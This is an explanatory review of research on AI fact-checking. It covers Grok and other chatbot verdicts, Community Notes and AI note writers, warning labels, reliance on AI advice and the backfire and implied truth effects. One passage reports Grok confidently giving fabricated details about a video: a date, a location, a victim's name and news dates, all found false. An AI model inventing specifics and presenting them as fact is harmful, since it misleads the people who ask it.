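# AI fact-checking: does it make beliefs more accurate, and do people trust it too much?

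## What AI fact-checking is and how its effects are measured

AI fact-checking is the use of artificial intelligence to judge whether a claim is true and tell people the result. Most of it now runs on large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Some directly answer people who ask about a claim, while others write corrections that a social media platform displays under misleading posts. The system's judgment (true, false or unsure) is called the verdict.

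In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a rumour spread on social media that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. Users of X (formerly Twitter) asked two chatbots about it: Grok, which is built into the platform, and a bot from the AI company Perplexity. Both bots wrongly answered that the claim was true, Al-Monitor (2025) reported. Anyone on X can ask such a question by tagging the bot's account under a post and typing something like "is this true?" The bot then replies in the same thread, where others can read its answer.

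Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, measured a median wait of 2.68 minutes for such answers in a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.7 million English-language requests for a fact-check to the two bots between February and September 2025. Grok became a fact-checker because users asked it to check claims, though fact-checking was not its main purpose, as DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) points out.

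### The forms a correction can take

A chatbot's reply is only one way to correct a claim, and findings about one form do not automatically carry over to another.

A warning label, the shortest form of fact-check, is a word or two on a post, such as "false" or "disputed", without reasons. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, describe labels as heuristic cues, signals that people act on quickly instead of working through an argument. Readers who want the reasons usually have to leave the platform to find them.

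A written fact-check supplies that argument. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, has described how this worked in its partnership with Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Fact-checkers chose claims from suspicious material that Meta had flagged, investigated them using primary sources, interviews and public data, and rated them. Meta then showed the false or misleading posts to fewer people and notified users who had shared them. This kind of correction both informs readers and limits the post's spread, so an experiment that measures only people's beliefs misses the second effect.

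Community Notes, X's system for notes written by its users, began as a pilot in January 2021. Contributors propose short notes on posts, and other contributors rate them. A scoring rule called a bridging algorithm favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, and only notes that pass appear to everyone. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes, though people still do the rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), reports that one AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. Because notes need this agreement between raters, they take time to appear. Bobek and colleagues found that, among posts in the Grok sample that eventually got a helpful note, the first one arrived a median of 21 hours after the post.

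A chatbot's reply gives a verdict and the reasons for it together, and nobody reviews it before it appears. Labels and notes appear to everyone who sees a post, while a chatbot mostly informs the person who asked. The median Grok reply had 44 views. People who ask are already questioning the claim, and they may take a correction differently from people who never doubted it.

In a longer dialogue, the user can object, ask for sources or raise a new doubt, and the chatbot responds to each point. In two experiments with a total of 705 Americans, He and colleagues let participants ask a chatbot as many questions as they liked about a headline before rating it. They argue that chatbots should be studied separately because a dialogue gives readers evidence and counter-evidence without having to search for it, even when that evidence is wrong.

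### How a language model reaches a verdict

An LLM learns from a large body of text which words tend to follow which. If it checks a claim without looking anything up, its verdict comes from those patterns. This can work well for an old claim that many people have written about, but the model has no information about events after its training text ends.

Web search fills part of that gap. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the model reads them before it answers. For example, the chatbot that He and colleagues built ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and could send several queries for one question, each returning up to 25 results. It was instructed to open with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", stay under 300 words, cite at least three sources and, where possible, include a fact-checking site such as Snopes.

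A model's accuracy in labelling headlines can depend on its set-up, including the sources it searches. He and colleagues made two versions of the bot with the same underlying model, one limited to left-leaning news outlets and the other to right-leaning ones. The left-leaning version labelled between 88% and 91% of true headlines correctly, and the right-leaning version between 80% and 86%. The two also had different instructions about which political outlook to convey, so the sources may not account for the whole gap.

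LLMs also sound confident whether or not they have good evidence, because they learned to produce fluent, specific prose. A date or place name in an answer may come from a reliable report, or it may just be the kind of detail that such answers usually contain. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLM responses "sound certain" even when they are wrong. For example, in September 2025 a CCTV video circulated in India with the claim that the culprit was an illegal immigrant from Bangladesh. When asked for details, Grok gave a date for the footage, a Mumbai suburb, the name of a man beaten to death there and the days on which the news had reported it. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News found that all of these details were wrong.

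Search does not reliably prevent this. Grok draws on current posts on X, and in the first hours of a war or disaster, many of those posts may simply repeat the rumour. Developers can let a model answer "unverifiable", but this helps only if the model detects that its evidence is weak.

### Why the platforms changed course

Professional fact-checking needs people to research each claim, and it has never kept up with the volume of posts. He and colleagues attribute the platforms' retreat from human fact-checkers partly to political pressure in the United States. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its US fact-checking partnerships with community notes. YouTube had started a notes system in 2024. TikTok followed in 2025 with Footnotes, which opened in the United States with almost 80,000 contributors, according to Engadget's *TikTok's Community Notes era starts today*. Poynter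 (2025) reported that Footnotes would run alongside TikTok's existing partnerships with more than 20 fact-checking organisations.

Chatbots became fact-checkers mostly because users began asking them to check claims. During India's four-day conflict with Pakistan in 2025, people turned to Grok, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for instant debunks. eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* connects this habit with the platforms' cuts to human fact-checking.

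By the autumn of 2026, Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes in its American notes program, and said that over 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) calculates that this amounts to 0.036 published notes per contributor and objects that the totals reveal little about effectiveness.

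Meta also says that notes now go on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did under the old programme. That may well be true, but the number of notes is a poor guide to the number of falsehoods corrected, because notes go on different posts and seem to differ in content. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up the posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. This comparison covers only the claims that one agency chose to check, and Meta replies that its system is young. Mantzarlis (2026), in the later *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 notes from the month before the November midterm elections. A quarter concerned US politics, and many notes offered context or opinion where a professional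 would have checked a fact.

Outside the United States, Meta still works with professional fact-checkers, reportedly with less money for 2026. On 9 September 2026, it announced tests of community notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing the professionals there, but gave no date for the switch. Loupia (2026) explains in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* that the public does not see the notes during the tests and that professional fact-checking continues. Separately, Meta says in its *Community Notes PAO* that it still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

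The Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, has objected to the plan. In March 2026 its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* raised serious doubts about notes as a main defence against harmful misinformation, because they appear late and few are published. The board based this judgment on the system's design and on research on similar systems, without evaluating how well the American system works. In September it added that notes cannot adequately replace fact-checking because they often rely on it, as reported in The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

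Chatbots also depend on human fact-checkers. He and colleagues attribute their bots' accuracy partly to instructing them to consult human fact-checking sites. Miller and colleagues explain that on X, questions to the chatbot such as "@grok is this true?" help determine which posts the AI note writers receive. A platform that drops professional fact-checkers may therefore weaken the tools meant to replace them.

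### Belief accuracy and discernment

Belief accuracy is how closely a person's beliefs match the facts. If the person sorts a list of headlines into true and false, the simplest measure is the share sorted correctly. Another measure, discernment, is the share of true items a person believes minus the share of false items they believe. Someone who believes every true headline and no false ones scores 100 percentage points, and someone who believes everything or nothing scores zero.

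Suppose a person judges ten headlines, five true and five false, and at first believes four of the true ones and three of the false ones. The table compares a correction that lowers belief in only the false headlines with one that makes the person more suspicious of all ten.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 20 points | 6 of 10 |
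| After a targeted correction | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 60 points | 8 of 10 |
| After general suspicion | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 20 points | 6 of 10 |

Both corrections reduce the number of false headlines believed from three to one, so a study that tested only false headlines would find them equally successful. But the suspicious person has also stopped believing two true headlines. That person is no better at telling true headlines from false ones and is right exactly as often as before.

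Outside the laboratory, general suspicion can lower accuracy rather than leave it unchanged, because people don't necessarily read equal numbers of true and false claims. Suppose the same percentages apply to 100 headlines, of which 90 are true. Before the correction, the person believes 72 true headlines and rejects 4 false ones, for 76 correct judgments. After becoming suspicious of headlines in general, the person believes 36 true ones and rejects 8 false ones, for 44 correct judgments. Discernment stays at 20 points, while accuracy falls from 76% to 44%. Accuracy, unlike discernment, depends on the mix of true and false items, so a study's mix affects how well its accuracy figures apply to ordinary reading.

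Many experiments use graded ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. Discernment is then the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, but trust in a headline is different from trust in the fact-checker. In a study by He and colleagues, participants rated how much they trusted the information in each headline on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust", which is close to asking whether they believed it. A person can report little trust in a fact-checker and still follow its advice. He and colleagues cite research in which fact-checks influenced even people who distrusted fact-checkers.

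Reliance is the behaviour of changing or keeping a judgment because of advice. It can be hard to measure, since a person who agrees with a chatbot may already have held the same view. Researchers therefore need to know what the person would have thought without the advice. They can ask for a judgment before and after the advice, as He and colleagues did, or randomly assign some people to get no advice and compare the groups.

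Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Suppose a chatbot checks the ten headlines from the table and gets eight right. A person who adopts all ten verdicts improves from six correct judgments to eight, but has overrelied on the two wrong verdicts. A person who ignores the chatbot stays at six and has underrelied on it wherever it would have corrected a mistake.

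Calibrated reliance means following an adviser more when it is more likely to be right and less when it is more likely to be wrong. For instance, a reader might accept a chatbot's verdict on a well-studied vaccine myth but withhold judgement on its verdict about an hour-old rumour. A high rate of agreement is therefore not enough to show that people trust AI too much. Researchers need to measure how much more often people follow the AI when it is right than when it is wrong.

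### Two meanings of "backfire"

In the strict sense, a backfire effect occurs when a correction makes people believe the falsehood more strongly. He et al. describe such effects as uncommon. People also use "backfire" more loosely to mean that fact-checking does harm of any sort.

Those harms include the tainted truth effect, in which a true item loses credibility because someone has wrongly flagged it. In the implied truth effect, false items without a label gain credibility because other items carry warnings, and readers take the missing label as a sign that an item is accurate.

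Strict backfire and tainted truths need separate terms because their causes are nearly opposite. Strict backfire happens when a person resists good advice and moves away from it, whereas a tainted truth results from following bad advice. Making a fact-checker more persuasive might reduce the resistance, but it would also increase the damage from a wrong verdict.

Whether AI fact-checking does more good than harm depends on three questions. Do its corrections make beliefs more accurate, counting true claims as well as false ones? Do people follow it more when it is right than when it is wrong? When it is wrong, what happens to their beliefs and to their trust in the source of the correction?

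## When following a fact-checker makes beliefs more accurate

On a true-or-false question, following advice can change a person's answer only if the person and the adviser disagree. Exactly one of them is then right, so switching to the adviser's answer either corrects a mistake or creates one. Advice makes answers more accurate overall if it corrects more mistakes than it creates.

### The arithmetic of advice

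For a person who gets advice from an AI, the change in accuracy is:

(share of cases where the AI is right and the person wrong × how often the person switches) − (share of cases where the AI is wrong and the person right × how often the person switches)

The formula assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated all four quantities from ten existing datasets, with a total of 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. On average, the AI was right in 77% of cases. The table compares its answers with those people gave without help. Readers can calculate the shares of cases where both were right or both were wrong by subtraction.

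| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 56% | 21% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 10% |

People alone were therefore right about 69% of the time. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases and switched in the other 20%. (In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), the measures corresponding to the 34% and the 80% have the names relative positive AI reliance and relative positive self-reliance.)

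These people therefore gained 21% × 34%, or 7.1 percentage points, from the advice and lost 13% × 20%, or 2.6 points, for a net gain of about 4.5 points. Someone who always followed the AI would have gained all 21 points and lost all 13, for a net gain of 8. Someone who followed it only when it was right would have gained 21. That is the most anyone could have gained from this advice, because in the other 10% of cases where the person was wrong, the AI made the same mistake.

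The 4.5-point gain is an illustration, and the real gain was probably smaller. Berger and colleagues also directly compared accuracy with and without advice, and those estimates imply a gain of about 3 points. The difference may arise because, in four of the datasets, different people judged the cases with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how often people switched by comparing the two groups.

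Only two of the ten datasets concern misinformation. One has 54 videos, half of them deepfakes. The other has 40 political headlines. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) paired these with verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5. The AI systems are also old. The one that judged hotel reviews was a simple classifier based on which words a review contained, and ChatGPT 3.5 scored only 52% on the headlines, partly because Berger and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer.

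Current models do better, at least when they can search the web. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on claims taken from X posts and their community notes. On a measure that gives equal weight to true and false claims, Grok-4.3 scored 83.8 out of 100 with web search and 53.9 without search or extended reasoning. If people switched as often as in the older studies, a more accurate AI would correct more of their mistakes and introduce fewer new ones.

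Newer models may also fail by not committing to a verdict. *LiveFact* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 received evidence that contradicted 1,390 fake claims. It labelled 83% of them fake and only three of them real, and most of its errors were failures to commit. The formula doesn't cover an "unsure" verdict, because it gives the reader no answer to switch to. Such a verdict can still do harm, since readers may take it as a hint that the claim is true or false.

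### When deference beats partial reliance

A person who always follows an AI fact-checker becomes exactly as accurate as the AI, so complete deference helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and hurts when it is less accurate. In the data from Berger and colleagues, the AI's accuracy was 77% and people's was 69%, so always following the AI would raise accuracy by 8 percentage points.

Following an AI's advice selectively is more accurate than always following it only if rejecting wrong advice avoids more errors than rejecting right advice leaves uncorrected. In these datasets it did not. Compared with always following the AI, people gained 10.4 points by rejecting wrong advice (80% of 13) and lost 13.9 by rejecting right advice (66% of 21). Their 80% rejection rate for wrong advice does not by itself show good judgment, because they also rejected most of the right advice.

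*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows how much the relative skill of people and AI matters. The design was the same for each task, and the AI was right 73% of the time. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the advice helped them a lot, but they would have done better by always following it. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was more accurate than either alone.

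This pattern is common. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found both results again in *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis of 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone and 0.35 below the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. Many of the studies in the analysis involve tasks quite unlike fact-checking, so the effects may differ in size for fact-checking.

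People combine well with AI on some tasks and badly on others. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) suggest this is because people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust it. Evidence from Berger and colleagues gives this only limited support. They sorted people by how accurate they were without help and found no systematic differences between strong and weak performers in how they used advice. A simpler explanation is that people tend to stick with their own answers, which does little harm to their accuracy when they are better than the AI but a lot when they are worse.

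As AI improves, always following it gives people more of the accuracy they could gain by choosing perfectly between its answers and their own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on a mixed set of hard questions. The model was right on 68.9% of them, while the majority answer among a few people was right on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Always following the model would thus add 19 percentage points to people's accuracy, out of about 28 that perfect choices could add. In the older datasets, always following the AI added only 8 of a possible 21 points. On factual questions that required searching for information, the model scored 86.7% and people 69.4%.

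Xu and colleagues also tried to identify when people should overrule the model. Their rules compared the model's confidence with people's, after adjusting both for past accuracy. The best rule scored 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone, because the model was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Still, this case for deferring to chatbots is limited, because a reader has to know that the AI is more accurate than they are on the kind of claim in question. A high average score doesn't establish that for an hour-old rumour. If everyone defers to the same AI, they will also share its mistakes, a social harm that measures of individual accuracy don't capture.

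### Telling good advice from bad

People can fail to benefit from advice because they follow it too rarely or on the wrong occasions. Berger and colleagues separate these two problems with signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people tell a signal (here, correct advice) from noise (wrong advice).

Imagine that each piece of advice strikes a person as more or less convincing. Correct advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is convincing too, so the two overlap. The person follows any advice that is convincing enough to pass some threshold. Two numbers then describe the person's behaviour:

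- Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between how convincing correct and wrong advice are on average, in standard deviations. At zero, the person can't tell them apart at all.
- Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold. A positive value means that the person tends to reject advice and a negative value that the person tends to accept it, whatever its quality.

Both come from how often people follow correct advice (the hit rate) and how often they follow wrong advice (the false alarm rate):

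d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. The d′ means people were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad, and the c means they were reluctant to follow either.

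The next table shows how accuracy would change if people behaved differently, keeping the same 21% and 13% of cases. It is a simplification, because Berger and colleagues calculated d′ and c separately for each dataset and found large differences between datasets.

| Behaviour when the person and the AI disagree | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Change in accuracy (points, to the nearest half) |
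|---|---|---|---|
| Average behaviour in the datasets | 34% | 20% | +4.5 |
| Same discrimination, no bias either way | 58% | 42% | +7 |
| Same discrimination, best possible threshold | 91% | 82% | +8.5 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | +8 |
| Strong discrimination (d′ = 2), no bias | 84% | 16% | +15.5 |
| Perfect selection | 100% | 0% | +21 |

People are so weak at discriminating between the AI's correct and incorrect answers that the best they can do is follow nearly all of them, which gains only half a point more than following all of them. Urging people to trust the AI more could therefore raise the gain from 4.5 points to about 8.5 at most. To gain more, they would have to get better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Explanations had no clear overall effect on discrimination or bias in the datasets that included them.

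The distinction also matters for judging whether people trust AI too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual practice of counting every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance can mislead. By that count, people in these datasets overrelied on the AI in a fifth of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right. But they also did worse than the AI alone would have, which suggests they followed it too little.

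Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare this with the rate of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. A person who follows the AI more often than that overrelies, and one who follows it less often underrelies. They separately count the accuracy a person loses by choosing the wrong occasions to follow the AI, which they call discrimination loss.

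The average figures above allow a rough version of this calculation. People followed the AI in about 29% of disagreements. If they had followed it equally often but only when it was right, they would have gained 9.7 points instead of 4.5. So about 5 of the 16.5 points separating them from perfect selection came from following the AI on the wrong occasions, and about 11 came from following it too rarely. This exaggerates what was achievable because a perfect selector, unlike the ideal decision-maker of Guo and colleagues, already knows the answers.

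### Keeping human and AI judgments separate

If people are bad at judging advice, a hybrid confirmation tree can combine their answers with an AI's without asking them to decide when to trust it. A person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. Both people still need to be good at the task itself.

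Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure rather than running it live. They combined judgments that people had already made without advice, using every possible pair of people for each case. Across the ten datasets, the tree was right 4.45 points more often than people who received AI advice (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). This figure compares two ways of using AI, and its closeness to the 4.5-point gain from advice is a coincidence. The advantage was 4.6 points on deepfakes. It was 3.0 points on headlines, the only dataset with written fact-checks, but the interval ran from −4.2 to +9.9, so it is unclear whether the tree does better there.

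The tree does better because tie-breakers side with the AI more often than people who receive its advice do. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tie-breaker chose the correct answer 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received advice adopted it. But when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received advice rejected it 80% of the time. Overall, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The tree was more accurate on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If those two differences stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage with an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

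Tie-breakers did badly when the AI was wrong because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the tree is most likely to beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people when people and the AI are about equally accurate and tend to make different mistakes. When everyone's errors overlap heavily, the tree can't beat both at any level of accuracy.

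Across the ten datasets, the tree was on average about 8 points more accurate than people alone, roughly the gain people would have made by always following the AI. Its main attraction is therefore that it comes close to the AI's accuracy while a human still approves every decision. Part of its advantage over advice comes from extra human work, because it needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while advice needs only one person.

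For fact-checking, the tree suits a newsroom or moderation team that has to decide whether to label a post. It is less useful to someone reading at home, who has no tie-breaker. It can also produce a decision without changing anyone's mind, because the first person may lose the vote and still believe the same thing.

### How the share of false posts changes the result

Even an accurate fact-checker can be wrong about most of the posts it flags as false, if false posts are rare. Suppose 5% of posts are false and a checker is right on 90% of true posts and 90% of false ones. Out of 1,000 posts, 50 are false and 950 are true. The checker flags 45 of the false posts and 95 of the true ones, so only 45 of the 140 flagged posts, or about 32%, are false.

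The share of false posts is called the base rate. The table shows how it affects the same checker.

| Share of all posts that are false | Share of flagged posts that are false |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 11% | 53% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |

Real base rates vary a lot between platforms. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers judged random samples of posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, weighted towards widely viewed posts. They found false or misleading content in about 1% of the posts on LinkedIn, 11% on X and 25% on TikTok. The samples covered subjects that attract misinformation, such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, so the share in an ordinary feed is probably lower.

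Base rates also determine whether following the checker makes a person more accurate. If 5% of posts are false, someone who believes everything is right 95% of the time. Following all of the checker's verdicts lowers that to 90%. In the advice formula, the checker corrects the person in 4.5% of cases and misleads them in 9.5%. Yet discernment rises from zero to 80 points, because the person now believes 90% of true posts and only 10% of false ones. With this checker, following every verdict is more accurate than believing everything only when more than 10% of posts are false.

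An experiment in which half of the headlines are false can't reveal this problem, because 90% of the checker's flags would be correct. On a platform that checks every post automatically, the error rate on true posts matters most. If 5% of posts are false, a checker that catches 90% of them must also clear more than 95% of the true posts for most of its flags to be correct. The problem is smaller for a chatbot that answers questions, because people tend to ask about claims they already doubt. If half of those claims are false, 90% of the checker's "false" verdicts would be correct, as in the experiment.

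## Experiments with warning labels

Warning labels are the simplest kind of fact-check to test. In most experiments, researchers show people a mix of true and false headlines, label false ones for a randomly chosen group, and compare that group's ratings with those of people who saw no labels. Before most of these experiments began, research on corrections in news articles had raised the fear that correcting people would strengthen their false beliefs.

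### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, made the backfire effect famous. In their experiments, undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some of the articles, chosen at random, also corrected it. The students then rated how much they agreed with the claim.

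In the first experiment, in autumn 2005, 130 students read an article quoting President George W. Bush on the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some also read a correction describing an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not read it. Among everyone else, the figures were 13% and 22%.

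A second backfire appeared in spring 2006, in a test of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Agreement among conservatives was 36% without the correction and 67% with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people mentally argue against an unwelcome correction and may end up with more arguments for their original view than they started with.

Their other results were less dramatic. When they repeated the Iraq experiment with a simpler article and a simpler question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Correcting the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research made conservatives and centrists less likely to believe it, but had no clear effect on liberals, whom they had expected to believe it. A fifth experiment, which they mention only in a footnote, found nothing substantial.

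Both backfires also came from small groups, with 33 conservatives in the Iraq results and 60 in the tax results. Only some of the 33 read the correction, so the doubling from 32% to 64% reflects the answers of a handful of students.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for the effect on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. None of the corrections backfired, even on the polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

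In an earlier draft of the same research, with 8,100 people and 36 topics, one correction did backfire, again on Iraq's weapons. Poynter (2016) reported that the backfire depended on how the correction was worded. That fits what happened when Nyhan and Reifler simplified their own materials. They had also wondered whether ambiguous wording gives people more room to argue.

Later work has mostly had similar results. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the fact-checker's political leaning. Warnings reduced false beliefs regardless of that leaning, and none backfired. Conservatives responded particularly well to fact-checkers from the other side, though liberals did not.

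Nyhan himself has since called the backfire effect "extremely rare in practice" and criticized journalists for treating two results out of five as a general rule (*Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, 2021). But false beliefs do last. In 2015, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

Nyhan's explanation is that the effects of corrections fade, politicians keep repeating the claims, and fact-checks miss the people who need them. Belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose when he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but had fallen back to its old level by 2012. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. A label avoids this last problem because it appears on the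 post that makes the claim.

The average benefit of a correction depends partly on which comparisons researchers average. Suppose 20% of people believe a claim before they hear it argued for, 60% believe it afterwards, and 30% believe it once they have also read a correction. The correction has removed 30 of the 40 percentage points that the misinformation added, leaving belief 10 points higher than at the start. A researcher who pools the 30-point drop with the 10-point remaining rise, as if both measured whether corrections work, will make the correction look weaker than it is.

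Butler and colleagues reanalysed a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of corrections to science misinformation, keeping these two effects separate. The original researchers answered in *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) that they had clearly labelled the two effects in their data, that meta-analysis is meant to combine different measures, and that they had mainly wanted to know when corrections work better or worse. The two groups disagree about how much corrections help on average, but neither defends the backfire effect.

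### How far labels reduce belief and sharing

Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed research on labels that people see with the claim. They concluded that these labels reduce belief in misinformation and its spread, generally across party lines. The size of the benefit depends on how a platform presents the label and what the post is about.

Warning labels might still fail with the people who most need them, because conservatives in the United States are more likely than others to see misinformation and less likely to trust fact-checkers. Martel told MIT's Sloan business school that most people don't see much misinformation.

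Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, tested whether labels work on people with little trust in fact-checkers. They first validated their survey measure of that trust with 1,000 people. They then pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts, either without labels or with labels on most of the false ones. On average, labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es reports in *Fact-checking works* (2024) that the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7% among people with low trust in fact-checkers.

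These are relative reductions. If 40 people in 100 would believe a false headline without a label, a 27.6% reduction means 29 would believe it with one. With the smaller effect among people who say they distrust the source, 35 would still believe it. Labels therefore reduce belief among these people by about half as much as they do on average, and in both cases most of those who would have believed a false headline still believe it.

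Labels don't work in every setting. *Examining the effectiveness of social media warning labels* tested two kinds of Twitter label on a false post about immigration and found no direct effect on how credible people thought the post was, or on whether they intended to share it. The labels' effect did vary with whether the post clashed with a person's worldview. One null result doesn't outweigh 21 pooled experiments, but an average across many headlines can hide topics on which a label does little.

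Discernment requires believing true headlines as well as doubting false ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People could tell true news from false quite well (the average ratings were 1.12 standard deviations apart), but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. An intervention that makes people more suspicious of news in general would therefore lead them to doubt more true news, which is already their more common mistake.

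*Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, a collection of datasets, is intended to settle how labels compare with other remedies on this point. The researchers are gathering raw data from many experiments and estimating how each intervention changes d′ and c, which here describe judgments of news instead of advice. A label that only makes people more wary in general would change c but not d′.

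### What a missing label suggests

Warning labels can mislead people about unlabeled posts, even when every label is accurate. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) predicted this from a simple model before testing it. A reader who sees no warning on a headline can't tell whether fact-checkers approved it or never looked at it. If there is any chance that they looked, the missing warning is weak evidence that the headline is true.

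As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader thinks a headline has a 50% chance of being true, and fact-checkers check 80% of all headlines and get 10% of those wrong. Out of 100 true headlines, they check 80 and wrongly flag 8, which leaves 92 without a warning. Out of 100 false headlines, they check 80 and correctly flag 72, which leaves 28. A headline without a warning therefore has a 92 in 120 chance of being true, or 77%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of coverage.

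| Share of headlines the reader thinks fact-checkers cover | Chance that a headline with a warning is true | Chance that a headline without a warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 10% | 63% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% |

Pennycook and colleagues expected the effect even among careful people because the reader's reasoning is correct. The effect is most harmful when readers overestimate how many headlines are checked. Someone who believes that fact-checkers look at 80% of headlines, when they look at 20%, will trust headlines without warnings far too much.

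To test the prediction, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 Americans online in the summer of 2017 and showed each of them 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half true and half fabricated. One group saw no warnings. The other saw six of the twelve false headlines labeled "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", the wording Facebook had adopted after the 2016 election. This group rated those six as somewhat less accurate than the control group did, and rated the remaining headlines, true or false, as somewhat more accurate.

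The warnings worked particularly well on false headlines that suited a participant's own politics. Under the theory behind the backfire effect, people resist corrections to protect their political identity, so the warnings should have worked worst on those headlines.

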